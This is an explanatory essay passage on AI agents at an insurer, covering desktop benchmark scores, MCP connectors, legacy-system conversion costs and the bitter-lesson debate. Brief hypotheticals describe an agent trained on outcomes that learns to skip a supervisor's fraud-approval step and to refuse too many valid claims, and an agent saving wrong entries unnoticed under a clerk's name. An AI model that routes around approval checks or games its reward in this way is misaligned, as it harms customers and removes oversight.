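These agents have become very good at short tasks. The benchmark OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But a clerk who does the same task all day would presumably do much better than 72.4%, so the comparison does not show that an agent would beat the insurer's own staff.

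Longer tasks are much harder. A successor, *OSWorld2.0* (2026), tests agents on long pieces of real-world computer work. It gives partial credit for tasks that an agent completes only in part, and Steel.dev lists both kinds of score:

| Model | Average score with partial credit | Tasks finished completely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% |

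A gap of this size would appear if every task had three equal parts and the agent got each part right 68% of the time, because it would then finish 31% of tasks (0.68³). The real tasks are less tidy, but partial credit overstates how well an agent would handle live claims. If the agent finds the right policy and calculates the right sum but pays the wrong person, the insurer loses money. Newer models will probably score higher, as they did on the earlier benchmark.

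Even with an 86% success rate, the agent would fail on 28 of 200 claims a day. The insurer could accept that if the agent stopped and referred uncertain cases to staff, but not if it saved wrong entries without anyone noticing. An agent that logs in as a clerk can do everything the clerk is allowed to do, and the old system may record its actions under the clerk's name. The insurer would have to give the agent a separate account with narrower permissions, if the old system allows it. An agent that has to check the screen after each click is far too slow for work such as DBS's fraud checks, which take less than 10 milliseconds.

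### Connectors give access but not agreement

A more reliable route is a connector, a program that lets an AI model request data or actions directly. The Model Context Protocol, introduced by Anthropic, is a common standard for building connectors. A programmer writes a small program, called a server, for each system. The server gives the model a list of actions, such as "find policy", with a description of each and the information it needs. The model picks an action and fills in the policy number, and the server passes the request to the system and returns the answer.

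The standard saves work because any compatible AI product can use the same server. An insurer that wants to use five AI products with all 20 of its systems would otherwise need 5 × 20 = 100 separate connections. With the standard, it needs 20 servers, and each of the five products has to support the standard once, for 25 pieces of work in total. Adding a sixth product takes one more piece of work instead of 20.

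But if the policy system has no API, a programmer must first find another way to connect the server to it, perhaps by reading its database directly or by running a screen script. With a screen script, the agent would use a modern connector, but the insurer would still depend on the old screen staying the same.

The standard also cannot make records agree, such as the insurer's two "claim date" fields. Suppose a storm hits on 3 March, the customer's cover ends on 5 March, and the customer reports the damage on 9 March. One server correctly returns 3 March from its system, and the other correctly returns 9 March. An agent that uses the first date will find that the policy covers the damage, but one that uses the second will refuse a valid claim. A good model may spot the conflict and ask. It is more likely to get this right if the server's description states which date the field contains, but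 someone who knows this has to write it down.

This problem seems to be common in large companies. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Pour Billions Into Enterprise Deployment* reports a survey in which 85% of large companies described their data as fragmented or only moderately integrated. The figure is less alarming than it looks, because "moderately integrated" could describe a company whose systems work well enough. PYMNTS argues that embedded engineers deal with processes and connections, while gaps in data and the rules for managing it need a different kind of work. In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. Engineers can't finish a connector without asking what the fields mean, but they may settle only the definitions their project needs.

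### What it costs to replace an old system

The insurer could use AI to convert a legacy system instead of working around it. Ojstersek describes a project in Japan in which OpenAI's engineers are helping a customer move old applications to newer technology. Moving one of these systems can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineers might spend one day asking the payments team what matters to them, the next building tests from the answers, and another writing the code that does the conversion. The model kept making simple mistakes, and the engineers reported the kinds of task it struggled with, such as converting COBOL, an old programming language, to the newer Java. OpenAI's researchers could then use the reports to improve the model.

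Writing code is therefore only one part of the cost. Suppose a conversion costs £100 million, divided as in the first column below. The figures are invented, but they show what happens if AI cuts the cost of writing code to a tenth, and if it also halves the cost of testing.

| £ million | Without AI | Code ten times cheaper | Testing also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the new code | 30 | 3 | 3 |
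| Testing | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Switching over | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Settling rules and definitions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 55.5 |

Even free code would save only 30% of this project's cost. A saving of nearly half would still be very valuable, and it could justify some conversions that the insurer had put off for years.

Testing can go faster because the old system provides the expected answers. The insurer can run 100,000 past claims through both systems and compare the results. If they differ on 500, some of the differences will be mistakes in the new code, which an agent can fix. Others will be old mistakes nobody had noticed, or rules everyone had forgotten. Perhaps the old system allows three extra days after a policy ends, and no one remembers why. The agent can't tell from the code alone whether the insurer still wants this rule, and dropping it could break a promise to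 customers.

AI can reduce the work involved in such decisions without making them itself. If an agent sorts the 500 differences into 12 causes and lists the claims each one affects, managers have 12 questions to answer instead of 500. Two departments may still disagree about what "claim date" should mean, and only someone with authority over both can settle it.

Switching to a new system is also hard to speed up. AT&T could cut the wires to a switchboard in minutes, but only after spending years preparing customers and equipment. An insurer has to train staff, move live claims and keep the old system ready in case the new one fails. DBS has plenty of software engineers and uses AI widely, but it still planned several years for its mainframe programme.

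OpenAI's tax project shows how much checking people may still need to do when AI reads the documents. For rental property, engineers and accountants took six weeks to bring the tool to 90% precision (the share of its entries that were correct) and 90% recall (the share of required entries that it found). OpenAI expects to reuse what they learned on other complicated forms. But at 90% recall, the tool misses an average of three entries on a form that requires 30, so an accountant still has to go through the form.

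### The bitter lesson and the garbage can

All these methods are based on the assumption that someone has to work out how an organisation operates before AI can help it. Ethan Mollick questioned this in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, published in the newsletter One Useful Thing in July 2025. The "garbage can" comes from a theory that problems, solutions and decision-makers in organisations often meet by chance. He illustrates it with research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped what their companies really did. The teams found duplicated work and processes whose output nobody used, and one chief executive put his head on the table after seeing the map.

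In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described the "bitter lesson" that attempts to build human knowledge into AI had repeatedly lost to general methods with more computing power. The chess program AlphaZero, for instance, learned by playing against itself, without human advice about openings. Mollick suggests that the same might happen in organisations. A company that can define a good sales report and provide enough examples could train an agent on the results and let it work out how to produce one, however messy the company's processes are. The months that companies spend mapping their processes would then be wasted.

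Mollick compared two agents to illustrate this. Manus ran on hundreds of lines of handwritten instructions, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of its results. Both produced a reasonable chart of chess ratings, but when Mollick asked for a working Excel file, only ChatGPT agent's was free of errors. One informal test of one task proves little, and it did not cover work that requires someone's permission. Mollick wrote that the garbage can might still win.

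A reply, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), makes two practical objections. First, most organisations find it very hard to define success, whereas a chess program has either won or not. An insurer, for example, wants to pay valid claims quickly, refuse invalid ones, keep customers and spend little. An agent that learned mainly from the cost of settled claims might learn to refuse too many, and the insurer might not find out until customers complained or left. Second, an agent needs data on how the work gets done to learn which actions make a difference. Companies record few of the conversations and favours that keep a process going.

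Mollick's readers added that strange rules may have good reasons. One cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. At the insurer, the supervisor's approval causes delay, but it may also stop clerks from paying false claims to their friends. If it prevents one large fraud every five years on average, there is about an 82% chance (e^−0.2) that a given year has none to prevent. An agent trained on one year's results would probably learn to avoid the approval, because those results would show only the delay.

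Another reader of One Useful Thing, who had spent a career improving processes, pointed to unclear authority, where "everyone has to say yes, any ONE can say no". Training an agent better doesn't give it the right to overrule the compliance department. The agent might help by finding out exactly what compliance objects to, but only a manager can remove the veto.

OpenAI's engineers' later experience supports part of Mollick's argument. At the chip maker, a better general model replaced software that had taken months to write by hand, in line with the bitter lesson. The engineers still needed connections to data and tests that defined a good result, and they had learned what to test by joining the customer's team and studying chip design in their spare time. Companies may therefore need less specialised software than they expected, but so far they have still had to learn how their own work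 is done.

### AI that joins like a new employee

In a more ambitious version of the argument, AI is like a new employee. A clerk who joins the insurer gets a login, reads the manual, asks colleagues about the two claim dates and is useful within a few weeks. The insurer doesn't build an API for the clerk or rename the fields in its databases. An AI that could learn the job the same way would need no more preparation than a person does, and the insurer could copy what one AI clerk had learned to all the others instead of training each from the beginning.

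If such an AI existed, an organisation could gain from it without redesigning its process. Suppose the insurer spends £1 million a year on clerks, and the AI could do all their work, through the same screens and in the same order, for £100,000. The insurer would save £900,000 a year. Because the AI would replace whole jobs, the insurer would not have to find other work for clerks with an hour to spare.

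Current agents are not yet capable enough, since the models in the table finished only about a third of long computer tasks, though this may change quickly. Another difficulty is that new employees learn much of what they need from unrecorded conversations with colleagues. An AI could ask the same questions, but staff would have to answer them, perhaps while expecting it to replace them, and someone would have to check and store the answers.

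The insurer would also have to decide who answers for an AI's mistakes. A manager can discipline a clerk who pays a false claim, and can give a new clerk more authority as they prove reliable. The insurer could extend an AI's authority in the same way, starting with small claims. But like the startup founders whom Colaiacovo and Koning surveyed, its managers may prefer a person with AI to AI alone.

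Even a perfect AI clerk would cut an insurer's costs more easily than it would speed up claims. If claims wait a day for a supervisor's approval, they will still wait a day after the insurer replaces every clerk with AI. The insurer could give the supervisor's job to another AI, but it would have to redesign the process and decide whether one AI should approve another's work. An insurer that hired 500 human clerks in one week would also have to reorganise, however quickly they learned, because someone would need to divide the work among them, check it and deal with everything they passed on.
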